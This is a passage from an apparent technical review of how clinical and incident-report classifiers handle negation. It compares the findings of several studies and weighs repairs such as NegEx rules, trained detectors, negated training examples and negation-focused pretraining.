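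Logistic regression, which is not a neural network, gives each feature of a text a weight and adds up the weights. If the features are single words, the model can subtract a fixed amount for "no" but cannot make that amount depend on whether "agitation" also appears, so it can do no better than the cue shortcut.

The mistake was also rare. The reported rates imply that the model found 19 of the 31 negative descriptions in the test set of about 375 sentences and raised about one false alarm. Missed descriptions were a larger problem. For instance, the model had trouble with sentences in which a clinician doubted a patient's claim to be taking medication.

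In *MedError*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested four existing programs that extract facts from medical notes, using 4,237 notes from hospitals that had not developed the programs. The programs made 1,187 distinct errors, 707 of them false alarms and 480 misses. Annotators sorted the errors into 25 classes. The three most common were negation, facts that a note only implied, and terms that the program should have excluded, such as those in instructions to patients.

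These figures do not show how often neural classifiers fail on negation. Liu and colleagues name negation as a main source of error in two tasks: finding cognitive problems such as delirium, using hand-written rules, and finding social problems such as food insecurity, using both rules and a transformer. They do not count negation errors separately or report how many negated mentions the programs handled correctly. Negation errors may be common partly because medical notes contain so many negations.

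GPT-4o was the best of six language models at this sorting, but its F1 score against the human labels was only 0.51 when it had to choose among 26 classes. Newer models may do better, but a developer who used one to count negation errors would still need people to check the count.

### A severity ranking of 101,239 reports

Chen, Islam and colleagues used 101,239 incident reports from January 2017 to March 2025. The committee had reviewed 2,675 of them and judged 1,037 to be severe, meaning they involved substantial harm, such as a life-threatening outcome or death. The researchers counted the 98,564 reports that never reached the committee as not severe.

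Their best model was a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they trained to rank reports. It learned from comparisons which reports should come higher, and it gives each report a score that determines its rank instead of predicting a class. They tested it on a random 20% of the reports. The table shows the share of severe reports that each method placed in its top 200. The report counts are estimates based on that 20%.

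| | Reviewed reports only | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the test | about 535 | about 20,250 |
| Severe reports in the test | about 207 | about 207 |
| Found by the ranking model | 83% | 77% |
| Found by the same model trained as a classifier | 69% | 63% |
| Found by the severity rating of the person who filed the report | 41% | 21% |

The ranking model did well, given that a list of 200 can hold at most 97% of 207 severe reports. It also found 81% of severe reports when the researchers trained it on the earliest reports and tested it on the latest.

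The study gives no separate results for negated text. Its error analysis groups mistakes by severity category and by model, so it does not show whether a misclassified report denied an injury.

The overall results do limit how much damage negation blindness can have done. About 160 of the top 200 reports in the full test were severe, so no more than about 40 places can have gone to reports that merely denied something serious. Another 47 or so severe reports did not make the list, and the cue shortcut could be responsible for some of those. (Both numbers depend on the assumption that reports the committee never saw were not severe.)

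A model could rank reports well by severity without using negation, because severe reports often contain other evidence, such as a transfer to intensive care or a death. It could also handle "no fracture" well and "no amputation" badly, and an overall performance figure would not show the difference.

Chen, Islam and colleagues experimented with a common training technique that could affect how these models handle negation. They randomly discarded some non-severe reports so that severe ones made up a larger share of the training data. In the earlier example with 400 denied fractures and 100 real ones, discarding 90% of the non-severe reports would leave about 40 denied fractures. The best probability estimate for a classifier that ignores negation would then rise from 0.20 to 0.71, so it would raise false alarms over denied fractures instead of missing real ones.

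### How denied injuries can displace severe reports

If reviewers read every report above a certain score, a false alarm only creates extra work. But if they have time for only 200 reports, each false alarm they read takes the place of another report. Negation blindness can then leave severe cases unread, even though its direct effect is to make harmless reports look severe.

The published results for all reports imply about 95 severe reports in the first 100 places and 65 in the next 100. Suppose the model became blind to negation and moved 30 non-severe reports with phrases like "no fracture, no head injury" into the top 200, displacing the 30 lowest-ranked reports on that list. If about 65% of the displaced reports were severe, as in the second hundred overall, the list would lose about 20 severe reports.

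| | Original list | After 30 denied injuries enter |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reports in the top 200 | 160 | 140 |
| Non-severe reports in the top 200 | 40 | 60 |
| Severe reports not on the list | 47 | 67 |
| Share of severe reports found | 77% | 68% |
| Accuracy over all 20,250 reports | 99.6% | 99.4% |

The 30 reports are 0.15% of all non-severe reports. They take about 10 percentage points off the share of severe reports found but barely change accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would probably miss the problem. The loss would be smaller if the last 30 places contained fewer severe reports than the rest of the second hundred, which is likely in a good ranking.

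The cue shortcut could cause the same loss. If "no" lowered the score in reports like "no delay in calling the team, but the patient died", 20 less serious reports could replace 20 severe ones on the list. The share of severe reports found would again fall to 68%, so a developer couldn't tell from this figure which fault the model has.

To find out whether denials of injury are keeping non-severe reports in the top 200, the developer could delete the sentence that denies an injury from each one and score it again. If a report drops off the list, the denial was keeping it there. In severe reports that did not make the list, the developer could delete "no" where it applies to something harmless and see whether the reports move up.

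### Stated facts and predicted outcomes

Whether a denied injury or symptom should affect a classifier's score depends on what the score is for. A classifier that detects fractures described in a report should treat "no fracture" as a negative. But when the task is to predict what will happen to a patient months later, a denied symptom may still be useful evidence, because somebody had a reason to ask about it.

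*Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes* (Bunnell, Tsalatsanis and colleagues, 2025) tested the same types of model on both detection and prediction. It compared patients who had a diagnosis code for intentional self-harm with similar patients who did not. The models used notes written within 24 hours of the event for detection, and notes from one to six months earlier for prediction. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the code gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

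| Model | Detecting current self-harm | Predicting later self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (counts words) | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Random forest (counts words) | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network (uses word order) | 0.99 | 0.81 to 0.82 |

Bunnell and colleagues point out that a model that counts single words may misclassify a note that says "not suicidal". They suggest that the convolutional network has a better chance of detecting the negation because it keeps the words in order, but they did not test this or report separate results for negated text.

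The small gap between the random forest and the network suggests that word order, and therefore negation, contributed little here. In prediction, the gap was not statistically significant. Two of the most important words for detection were "ed", for emergency department, and the stem "suicid". Several others came from the name of the Baker Act, a Florida law on emergency mental health examinations. The patients without self-harm were chosen at random from the general records, so their doctors probably had less reason to ask about suicide. In such a comparison, even "denies suicidal ideation" can be a sign that a patient belongs to the self-harm group, and a model that ignores "denies" may lose little accuracy.

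An invented example shows how this changes the ideal sensitivity to negation. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and knows which ones later harmed themselves. The last column gives the raw score for each rate.

| What the notes contain | Patients | Later self-harm | Rate | Ideal raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient reports suicidal thoughts | 200 | 10 | 5% | −2.9 |
| Patient denies suicidal thoughts | 800 | 8 | 1% | −4.6 |
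| No mention of suicidal thoughts | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% | −6.2 |

On the three-score measure, the ideal sensitivity is (−2.9 + 4.6) / (−2.9 + 6.2), or about 0.5, which would usually be a fault in a detection task. A model with a sensitivity of 1 would give patients who deny suicidal thoughts the same score as patients whose notes never mention them, underestimating the first group's risk by a factor of five.

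The right risk score for a denial also depends on the hospital. If staff ask every patient the same question, a denial doesn't mean that they were worried, and the risk might be no higher than for a patient whose notes don't mention the symptom. A model that learned to score denials correctly in one hospital could therefore give misleading scores in another. A minimal pair can show how much a denial changes the predicted risk. To check whether that change is right, developers would need outcome data, so that they could compare predicted and actual rates separately for patients whose notes report the symptom, deny it or don't mention it.

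A severity ranking is closer to detection, since the event has already happened. But the first report may be incomplete, and the committee may learn more before it decides, so a report that says "no obvious fracture" may still justify a slightly higher score than one that doesn't mention a fracture.

### Combining many notes into one risk score

Levy and colleagues compared 4,584 veterans who died by suicide with 22,657 who did not, matched by hospital, date and REACH-VET risk. Because both groups had similar risk scores, a mention of suicide should distinguish them less than in the previous study, and whether the patient confirmed or denied it should matter more. The best AUC from text alone was 0.644. Adding information such as diagnoses and prescriptions raised the best results to about 0.75.

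The study has no results on negated text, and two steps in preparing the notes may have removed information about negation. The first step removed common function words such as "the", "and" and "was". Standard lists of such words often include "no" and "not". If this list did, "no suicidal thoughts" became "suicidal thoughts" before it reached the model, and training could not have restored the difference. However, the published lists of important words still contain "any", "all" and "being", which many standard lists would have removed, so "no" may have survived too. The second step deleted punctuation, so "No fever. Suicidal thoughts since Monday" would lose the full stop that marks the end of the negation.

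The models then averaged the vectors of all the words in each note, and the researchers averaged the predictions for all of a patient's notes. Patients in the highest risk group had more than 200 notes each on average. A single denial or admission could therefore have very little influence on a patient's score.

*Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether a patient with heart failure in intensive care will die in hospital. The model divides the admission notes into chunks and bases the patient's score on the chunk with the highest predicted risk. If nine chunks have a predicted risk of 0.1 and a tenth gets 0.8 because the model ignores the negation in a list of denied symptoms, the maximum is 0.8, while the average would be only 0.17. Averaging reduces the effect of such an error,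 but it can also hide a real warning that appears in only one chunk.

Some benchmarks cover negation in health-related text, such as NADE, which uses tweets about drug side effects, and some studies have tested classifiers that flag radiology reports. None of the studies of severity, suicide or heart failure includes a comparable test.

### Negations that raise the risk

Some negations make a report more serious. "Not breathing" and "no pulse" describe emergencies, and "no harness" describes a missing safeguard. Aviation reports can contain both reassuring negations, such as "no injuries", and alarming ones, such as "the landing gear did not extend".

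The table shows how two faulty severity classifiers would score such phrases. One ignores negation, and the other lowers the score whenever it finds a negation cue.

| Phrase | Correct effect of the negation | Classifier that ignores negation | Classifier that lowers the score for any cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no fracture" | Lower severity | Score too high | Roughly right |
| "no loss of consciousness" | Lower severity | Score too high | Roughly right |
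| "not breathing" | Higher severity | Score too low | Score even lower |
| "no harness" | Higher severity | Score too low | Score even lower |

Testing only denied injuries would therefore miss the second classifier's worst errors. Deleting every negated term before classification would also be a mistake. Chopard and colleagues suggest using a rule-based program to find and exclude negated terms, which makes sense for their task because "no chest pain" is not an adverse event. But a severity classifier that excluded "breathing" from "not breathing" would lose the most important fact in the report.

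The three-score measure also needs care with these phrases. Suppose a classifier gives a report a raw score of −3 if it says the patient was breathing, 4 if it says the patient was not breathing, and −1 if it doesn't mention breathing. The sensitivity is (−3 − 4) / (−3 + 1) = 3.5. A value this far above 1 is reasonable here because reports seldom mention breathing when it is normal. A report that doesn't mention it is therefore almost as reassuring as one that says the patient was breathing, while one that says the patient was not breathing is alarming.

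Words other than negations can also reverse a meaning. Chopard and colleagues found that their model could not tell that "decreased mobility" is a harm while "decreased pain" is an improvement. As with negation, the effect of "decreased" depends on the word that follows it.

*Transformer Models Enhance Explainable Risk Categorization of Incidents Compared to TF-IDF Baselines* (2025) has the closest examples to missing safeguards. It used 617 German incident reports from a university hospital, with a median length of 23 words, to compare a German version of BERT with a simpler model that weighs individual words. The models had to sort the reports by type of problem (organisation, treatment, documentation or consent), not by severity.

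In the simpler model, "without" was one of the strongest signs of an organisational problem. The study attributes this to frequent phrases such as "without central monitoring", and treats the word as a feature of sentence structure with little meaning. But the absence of monitoring may be what made the incident an organisational problem, and a report that said "with central monitoring" might have belonged in a different category. The study did not test pairs of reports that differed only in this way, so we don't know whether the German BERT model used the negation or just the word "monitoring".

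### Explanations that leave out the negation

Developers often add explanations to risk scores so that users can check the scores. These explanations can hide negation blindness if they show the alarming words without the cues that negate them.

Gao, Liu and colleagues used integrated gradients to find which parts of the admission notes mattered most to their heart-failure model. To make the results easier to read, they removed numbers, separators and tokens with only one or two characters. That rule would remove "no", which made up 49% of negations in the medical documents that Nawaz and colleagues cite. It would keep "not", "denies" and "without". (The article does mention "in" and "to" as common words with high scores, so the researchers may not have applied the rule at every stage.)

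The published list includes "pain", "pneumonia", "fall" and "shock". These words seem reasonable for a model that predicts death, but the list doesn't show whether the patients had pneumonia or their notes said "no pneumonia". The researchers acknowledge that negation can change the meaning of words such as "fall", and propose accounting for it in future work.

Keeping short words would not solve the problem, because the list contains only the highest-scoring tokens. In the earlier example of a fully sensitive classifier, integrated gradients gave "fracture" a score of 2.5 in "no fracture" and "no" a score of −2.5. In an almost blind classifier, the scores were 4.95 and −0.05. The list would show "fracture" and omit "no" in both cases, so a reader could not tell the two classifiers apart.

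Levy and colleagues face a similar difficulty because their word ranking combines notes that report a suicide attempt with notes that deny one. They calculated a word's importance from how far its vector differed from the average for the note, in the parts of the vector that most influenced the prediction. Words such as "suicide", "harm" and "attempt" ranked highly for one of their models, as people would expect of a suicide-risk model.

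An explanation is easier to check when it shows the whole text. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, designed an interface that does this for staff who file incident reports. After a staff member describes an event, a classifier suggests the two most likely event types, such as "medication related" or "equipment", and the interface uses LIME to highlight the words that influenced the suggestion. The staff member then chooses the event type. If the interface highlighted "fracture" in "no fracture", the staff member could still see "no" next to it.

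The classifier used vectors from RoBERTa to predict event type, but not severity, and was right for 95 of 126 test reports. Two graduate students judged whether at least one highlighted word was relevant to the predicted event type. The classifier was right 84% of the time when they found a relevant word and 52% of the time when they did not, so users have some reason to doubt a prediction when the highlighted words seem irrelevant.

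However, this test would not reveal negation blindness. If a severity classifier labelled "no fracture" as severe and highlighted "fracture", a reviewer would probably judge the word relevant and trust the wrong prediction more. A better test would check whether the highlighted words support the prediction in the sentence where they occur.

Chen, Cohen and colleagues also found that "not" was one of the five most common influential words for problems with the coordination of care. They cite it, along with "was" and "till", as a sign that the classifier sometimes relies on irrelevant words. That may be right, but another of the five words was "follow". A typical coordination problem is that staff did not follow an instruction, and "not" is essential to the meaning of such a report. If the designers removed "not" from the explanations, users would see "follow" highlighted on its own. The researchers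 have not yet tested the interface with users, so nobody knows how often they would notice the omission.

In the German study, "not" was prominent in SHAP explanations for documentation problems, and "lacking" in those for organisational and treatment problems. The study suggests that "not", together with words such as "I" and "check", reflects a style in which staff describe their own mistakes, as in "I didn't check the sensor in time". If so, the model may have learned that a missed check is a documentation problem, or only that "not" and "check" are common in such reports. A list of separate words doesn't show which word "not" applied to, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

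To make negation visible, a display would have to show the full sentence and mark negative scores as well as positive ones. It could also show the classifier's score for the same sentence without the negation cue, as in the paired attribution check. For "no fracture", severity scores of −2.0 with "no" and 3.0 without it would show the user that the classifier responds to the negation, while scores of 2.9 and 3.0 would show that it almost ignores it.

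## Experiments in making models respond to negation

Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues (2021), in *NADE*, built a test for programs that search tweets for side effects of drugs. Running the same test before and after a repair makes it easier to judge whether the program handles negation better. The test has 468 real tweets, of which 200 report a side effect, 195 mention none and 73 deny one, as in "No pain no inflammation".

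The programs were versions of BERT that mark the words describing a side effect. The researchers first trained them on 1,627 tweets that either reported a side effect or mentioned none. BERT then made 73.4 false extractions (an average over five runs) on the 73 denials, about one per tweet. On the 195 tweets with no side effect, it made 42.6, about one for every five.

### A filter or more negated examples

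Scaboro and colleagues tried two ways to make the software handle negation. In one, a rule-based program called NegEx marked the negated terms in each tweet, and the software discarded any extraction that overlapped with them. In the other, the researchers added to the training data 253 of the tweets that four volunteers had rewritten to deny a side effect instead of reporting it. For example, "fluoxetine, got me going crazy" became "fluoxetine, didn't get me going crazy".

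| Version of BERT | False extractions, 73 denials | False extractions, 195 tweets with no side effect | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 42.6 | 50.2% | 65.6% | 56.8% |
| With the NegEx filter | 24.4 | 40.4 | 55.6% | 58.0% | 56.7% |
| With 253 negated examples | 23.2 | 35.8 | 58.9% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| With both | 13.6 | 35.8 | 58.7% | 58.0% | 58.3% |

Each repair removed about two thirds of the false extractions on denials. But the filter also lowered recall from 65.6% to 58.0%, discarding about one in nine correct extractions. For example, it wrongly discards the side effect in the tweet "After taking this drug I cannot sleep anymore" because the description contains a negation. The loss of recall cancelled the gain in precision, so F1 stayed the same.

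The added examples lowered recall by less than 2 points and raised F1 by more than 4. The improvement came from the negations in them, because adding 100 more tweets with no side effect did not change performance. The first 100 negated examples barely helped, leaving 69.0 false extractions on denials, but 150 reduced the number to 42.4 and 200 to 29.0.

For some models, one repair worked better than the other. SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, initially made 100.8 false extractions on denials. The filter reduced this number to 38.6, and the added examples reduced it to 65.2.

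All 253 added tweets contain a negation and no actual side effect. A model could therefore learn the cue shortcut and extract nothing from any tweet that contains "didn't". The small loss of recall suggests that BERT did not learn to ignore every such tweet, but the study gives no separate result for real side effects expressed with a negation.

### How NegEx finds negated terms

Chapman and colleagues published NegEx in 2001 for use on hospital discharge summaries, and many later systems build on it. Argüello-González, Aquino-Esperanza and colleagues (2023), in *Negation recognition in clinical natural language processing*, describe its parts, which work together roughly like this:

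1. Another program finds the medical terms in a sentence.
2. NegEx looks for trigger phrases within five tokens of each term. Some triggers come before the term, such as "no sign of", and others come after it, such as "was ruled out".
3. It ignores pseudo-negations, which contain a negation word but don't negate the term, such as "not only".
4. It ends the scope of a trigger at a termination term, such as "but".
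5. It marks any medical term still within the scope of a trigger as negated.

These rules need no training data, and a developer can see why they gave a result. But they can fail on simple sentences. In "There was no delay, and a fracture was found", "fracture" is within five tokens of "no", so NegEx would mark it as negated unless "and" is a termination term. If the developer makes "and" a termination term, NegEx will miss the negated rash in "no fever and rash".

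Van Es and colleagues counted such errors in Dutch medical records. ConText, a relative of NegEx in which a negation applies by default to the rest of the sentence, wrongly marked 331 terms as negated. In 136 cases it extended a negation too far, and in 119 the negation applied to a different term, as in "no further investigation of weight loss". A Dutch version of RoBERTa, which the researchers had trained on labelled records, wrongly marked only 85. Of these errors, 32 came from a negation that applied to a different term and none from extending a negation too far. Training thus greatly reduced this form of the cue shortcut without removing it.

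The rules did almost as well as RoBERTa on radiology reports, with an F1 of 0.93 against 0.96. On general practitioners' notes, which are much less regular, they scored 0.73 against 0.93. Many of the negations the rules missed used a minus sign after the symptom. Adding the sign as a trigger would create new errors, because the program would then treat "infection" as negated in "infection-induced disease".

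### Adding a neural network to the rules

Argüello-González and colleagues combined the rule-based system NegEx with a convolutional network to detect negation in Spanish medical records. NegEx checks each term first, and the network classifies only the terms that NegEx does not mark as negated. The network can therefore catch negations that NegEx misses, but it cannot correct terms that NegEx wrongly marks as negated.

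On two public datasets, adding NegEx reduced the network's errors from 98 to 12 of 1,172 terms in one and from 2,765 to 803 of about 11,400 in the other. But both datasets contained only negated or uncertain terms, so a program that marked every term as negated would have made no errors. The results therefore don't measure how many real findings the rules wrongly marked as negated.

In a test on the researchers' own records, which included both kinds of term, adding NegEx raised the network's F1 on terms that were not affirmed only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85. The combined system had an F1 of 0.86 on 6,710 terms from a different source of records. It found 83% of the terms that were negated, uncertain or only recommended, and 90% of the terms it put in this group belonged there.

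### What detection adds to a prediction

*Negation Detection for Clinical Text Mining in Russian* (Funkner, Balabaeva and Kovalchuk, 2020) tested whether better negation detection improves a risk model's predictions, using 3,434 records of patients who had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Russian hospital staff often ask new patients about past strokes and heart attacks, so the records contain many denials. A keyword search counts a patient who denies a heart attack as having had one.

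The researchers trained a detector to classify each of five conditions as reported, denied or not mentioned in a record. The detector was a set of decision trees trained on word counts, and its average F1 ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across the conditions. The researchers then predicted which patients would have surgery, with and without the detector.

| Model | Text only, without detector | Text only, with detector | Text and other data, without detector | Text and other data, with detector |
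|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The rise from 0.39 to 0.71, the largest in the study, applies to one type of model that used only the conditions found in the text. When the models also had data such as laboratory tests, detecting negation improved F1 by no more than about 0.01, apparently because the other data supplied much of the same information. When the researchers predicted the outcome of treatment from text alone, only the random forest improved, from 0.32 to 0.42.

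The keyword search could not respond to negation at all, so these gains may be larger than those for a neural classifier that already partly responds to it.

### Learned detection in radiology

Some hospital software highlights alarming words in radiology reports so that doctors don't overlook them. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* (Weng, Liu and Chen, 2023) examined 6,000 reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan. About 39% of the important words, such as "fracture" and "tumor", were in statements that denied a finding or mentioned it without suggesting that it was present. A detector that ignores negation would get all of these wrong. Training therefore penalizes such a detector much more than it penalizes a severity classifier that ignores negation when few denials affect the label.

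The researchers fine-tuned nine transformers to mark these statements. They then compared the best one, ALBERT, with a version of NegEx whose rules they had adjusted to the hospital's reports. On the important words, ALBERT had an F1 of 0.991 and NegEx had 0.921.

The effect on highlighting is easier to interpret. Without a filter, 75.2% of highlighted words referred to real or possible findings. Filtering with NegEx raised this to 98.6%, and filtering with ALBERT raised it to 99.8%. But NegEx hid 4.1% of the words that should have been highlighted, while ALBERT hid 0.3%.

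Part of ALBERT's advantage came from the way the researchers defined the task. NegEx made 87 errors and ALBERT made nine. Of NegEx's errors, 37 involved speculation, such as advice to have another scan to exclude a small infarct (tissue that has died for lack of blood). Whether such a sentence suggests a real finding can depend on the sentence before it, but NegEx processes one sentence at a time. NegEx also made simpler errors. It missed the negation in "1.No evidence of tumor" because there was no space after the number, and it treated "No improvement of the tumor" as "No tumor".

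The researchers used different search words to choose the training reports (such as "fracture" and "pneumothorax") and the test reports (such as "tumor" and "metastasis"). ALBERT's high score suggests that what it learned about negation was not limited to a few conditions, although the training reports may have mentioned tumours too.

Labelling thousands of reports takes experts a long time. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (October 2026), Weng, Huang and colleagues tested whether large language models could do it instead. They reused the 6,000 reports and gave each language model ten solved examples. Each model then deleted the negated statements from every report, and these deletions served as labels for training smaller transformers. The table gives F1 scores on the important words after training on 4,200 reports.

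| Source of the labels | BERT | ALBERT | Bio_ClinicalBERT | Language model used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.984 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.949 | 0.972 | 0.969 | 0.974 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.924 | 0.947 | 0.967 | 0.950 |

Human labels were slightly better, with an average advantage of 0.022 when there were at least 1,260 training reports and 0.042 when there were 840 or fewer. GPT-5.3 Chat could label the 4,200 reports for about $76, plus 6 to 12 hours of expert work on the prompt, while labelling them by hand would take an estimated 63 to 126 hours. Once trained, ALBERT processed the 1,200 test reports for about one cent, compared with $21.80 for GPT-5.3 Chat.

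BERT could be worse at detecting negation symbols than the averages suggest. It found 96.8% of negations like "(–) Metastasis" after training on human labels, but only 66.1% after training on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat. GPT-5.3 Chat itself found 97.2% of them in the test reports. The cause is unclear, but evidently a model can miss these negations even when the model that labelled its training data detects them well. The test reports contained no important word with an affixal negation, such as "nontumoral", so they provide no evidence about that form.

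All the reports came from the three branches of one hospital, although the paper describes the study as multisite. The paper combines the branches' results instead of giving the accuracy at each, and it includes no tests of the detectors at other hospitals.

Other evidence suggests that accuracy could fall sharply on other kinds of text. In the 2023 study, the detector NegBERT scored 0.393 on the radiology reports after training on product reviews. Training it on the hospital's own reports raised its score to 0.981. Some of the original gap came from labelling rather than language, because the hospital's labels included certain kinds of speculation.

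Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2022), in *Improving negation detection with negation-focused pre-training*, tested how well NegBERT finds negation cues across five collections of text, including biology papers, product reviews and veterinary notes. Its average F1 was 90.6% when the training and test texts came from the same collection and 69.6% when they came from different ones. They then pretrained the model further on about 1.4 million sentences with negations, training it to restore hidden cues such as "No". This raised the average on new collections by about 3 points, leaving most of the gap.

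### Negation in pretraining

A detector works alongside a classifier without changing it. Other researchers have tried to make the underlying language model more sensitive to negation before fine-tuning.

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, took sentences from Wikipedia and negated them automatically. BERT received an original sentence followed by its negation with one word hidden, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ____". Training penalised the model for predicting "soul":

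loss = −log(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of the original word. The loss is about 2.3 if *p* is 0.9 and about 0.1 if *p* is 0.1. In a second type of example, neither sentence had a negation, and training kept the model's predictions close to those of the original BERT.

The researchers then tested the model on negated facts, such as "iOS is not developed by ____". Averaged over four datasets, its top answer was the one the negation ruled out in 4% of cases, down from 9%. Its accuracy on the original facts hardly changed.

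Much of the benefit disappeared when Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned the model on large datasets. On natural language inference with added negations, their negation training raised accuracy from 65.5% to 74.5% after fine-tuning on the small RTE dataset. After fine-tuning on the much larger SNLI and MNLI, the gains were only 1.8 and 0.3 points. They suspect that long fine-tuning overwrites what the model has learned about negation. Mixing their negated examples into the fine-tuning did not prevent the loss. A developer who starts from an improved model therefore still has to test the finished classifier on negation.

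Later methods changed a different part of BERT's pretraining, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows another. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) describe how Singh and colleagues (2023) created false continuations by adding a negation to the true next sentence. But if false continuations always contain an added "not", a model can learn to reject sentences with "not". Rezaei and Blanco reduced this risk by adding a negation to half of the sentences and removing one from the other half.

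They also introduced a second task, next-sentence polarity prediction, in which the model takes one sentence and predicts whether the next will contain a negation. For instance, "The weather report showed sunny skies" might be followed by "But it didn't stay that way." Training on either task alone raised the larger BERT's accuracy by about 3 points on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negations. Training on both gave a smaller gain. Their method used only the negation cues "not", "n't" and "never".

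### The NegCue corpus

Tan and Blanco used NegCue, a corpus of over 1.8 million examples from Wikipedia, to extend the polarity task to their full list of 214 cues. In one example, the model is given "The room was extremely hot and crowded" and has to predict a negation in the next sentence, which contains "uncomfortable". They trained separate versions of each model on affixal, single-word and multi-word cues. As a control, they trained each model to recognise true next sentences using only text without negations. The table shows accuracy on CondaQA.

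| Model | Before | Control | Single-word cues | Multi-word cues | Affixal cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 46.8% | 46.0% | 48.3% | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 54.1% | 63.9% | 65.2% | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 48.6% | 32.3% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 50.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 58.9% | 51.8% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 59.6% |

Affixal cues gave the largest gain in every model. RoBERTa improved by 13.9 points, but the control without negations improved it by 9.8, so at most about 4 points can be credited to negation. Tan and Blanco conclude that generic training lowers performance, which is true of the other three models but not of RoBERTa on this benchmark. RoBERTa's 68.0% is only slightly above the 67.3% that the earlier method achieved with three cues.

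Affixal cues may help most because they are more varied. The most common, "unable", accounts for about 10% of affixal examples, while "not" accounts for 42% of single-word examples. To test this, Tan and Blanco trained new versions with six cues of each type and the same number of examples per cue. Affixal cues still came first or tied for first in all eight comparisons on two benchmarks, so variety does not explain the whole advantage. But for RoBERTa on CondaQA, their lead over single-word cues was only 0.3 points.

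The other four benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions, document search and two kinds of natural language inference. Most versions improved on them, but affixal cues were not always best. On ScoNe-NLI, an inference test, affixal cues lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.4% to 61.7%. On NMoNLI, the test that Geiger and colleagues built from sentences such as "The children are not holding flowers", RoBERTa rose from 6.0% to 14.0% with affixal cues and to 21.5% with multi-word cues. The rise to 21.5% is a relative gain of 258%, but the model still got almost four in five answers wrong.

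Models fine-tuned directly on the training examples for these two inference tests reached over 99% accuracy on several parts of them. Training on negated examples of the developer's own task, when they are available, is likely to help far more than general pretraining. However, such high scores may not carry over to other wording, as the work on HateCheck showed.

A simpler approach, for models that follow instructions, is to change the prompt. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, added warnings such as "Pay attention to any negation" to prompts that asked whether a statement was true. The largest gain was 3.2 points, and some models got worse. Moving a warning from one side of the question to the other changed one model's accuracy by 2.2 points, so part of the gain may have little to do with negation.

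Researchers have also used measurements from inside models to guide training. Yoon and colleagues enlarged the change that negation already causes in a model's scores. *NAST* (2026) chooses which layers of a chest X-ray model to train by tracing how negation affects the model.

### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it needs | What it can break | Tested on new domains | Tested on scope | Tested for the cue shortcut |
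|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx and similar rules | A list of phrases suited to local writing | Hides real findings | Yes, with uneven results | Yes | Yes, by counting errors |
| NegEx with a neural network | Phrases and labelled records | Keeps the false negations from NegEx | Yes, on a second source of Spanish records | Not separately | No |
| Trained detector | Often thousands of labelled reports | Hides a few real findings | Yes, with large losses | Yes | Yes, by counting errors |
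| Negated training examples | A few hundred rewritten texts | Lowers recall slightly | No | No | No |
| Further pretraining on NegCue | Over a million automatically labelled sentence pairs | Lowers accuracy on some tests | Several tasks, but no clinical reports | Yes, through edited passages | Not separately |

The right choice depends partly on what the classifier is for. A filter suits a program that lists the conditions a patient has, but it would hide alarming negations from a severity classifier and denied symptoms from a risk model. The Russian detector keeps "denied" and "not mentioned" as separate labels, so a risk model could use both.

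Adding negated examples to the training data changes the classifier itself, so it needs no extra program when it runs. For a severity classifier, the examples would have to include alarming negations, such as "no pulse", and sentences in which the negation cue applies to something harmless. Otherwise the classifier could go from ignoring negation to treating any negation cue as a sign of low severity.

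CondaQA offers some evidence on scope because it includes versions of each passage that people edited to change what the negation applies to. On this part, a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers a question correctly for both the original and edited passages. Training on affixal cues raised RoBERTa's result from 26.8% to 46.0%, so even the improved model failed more than half of these pairs.
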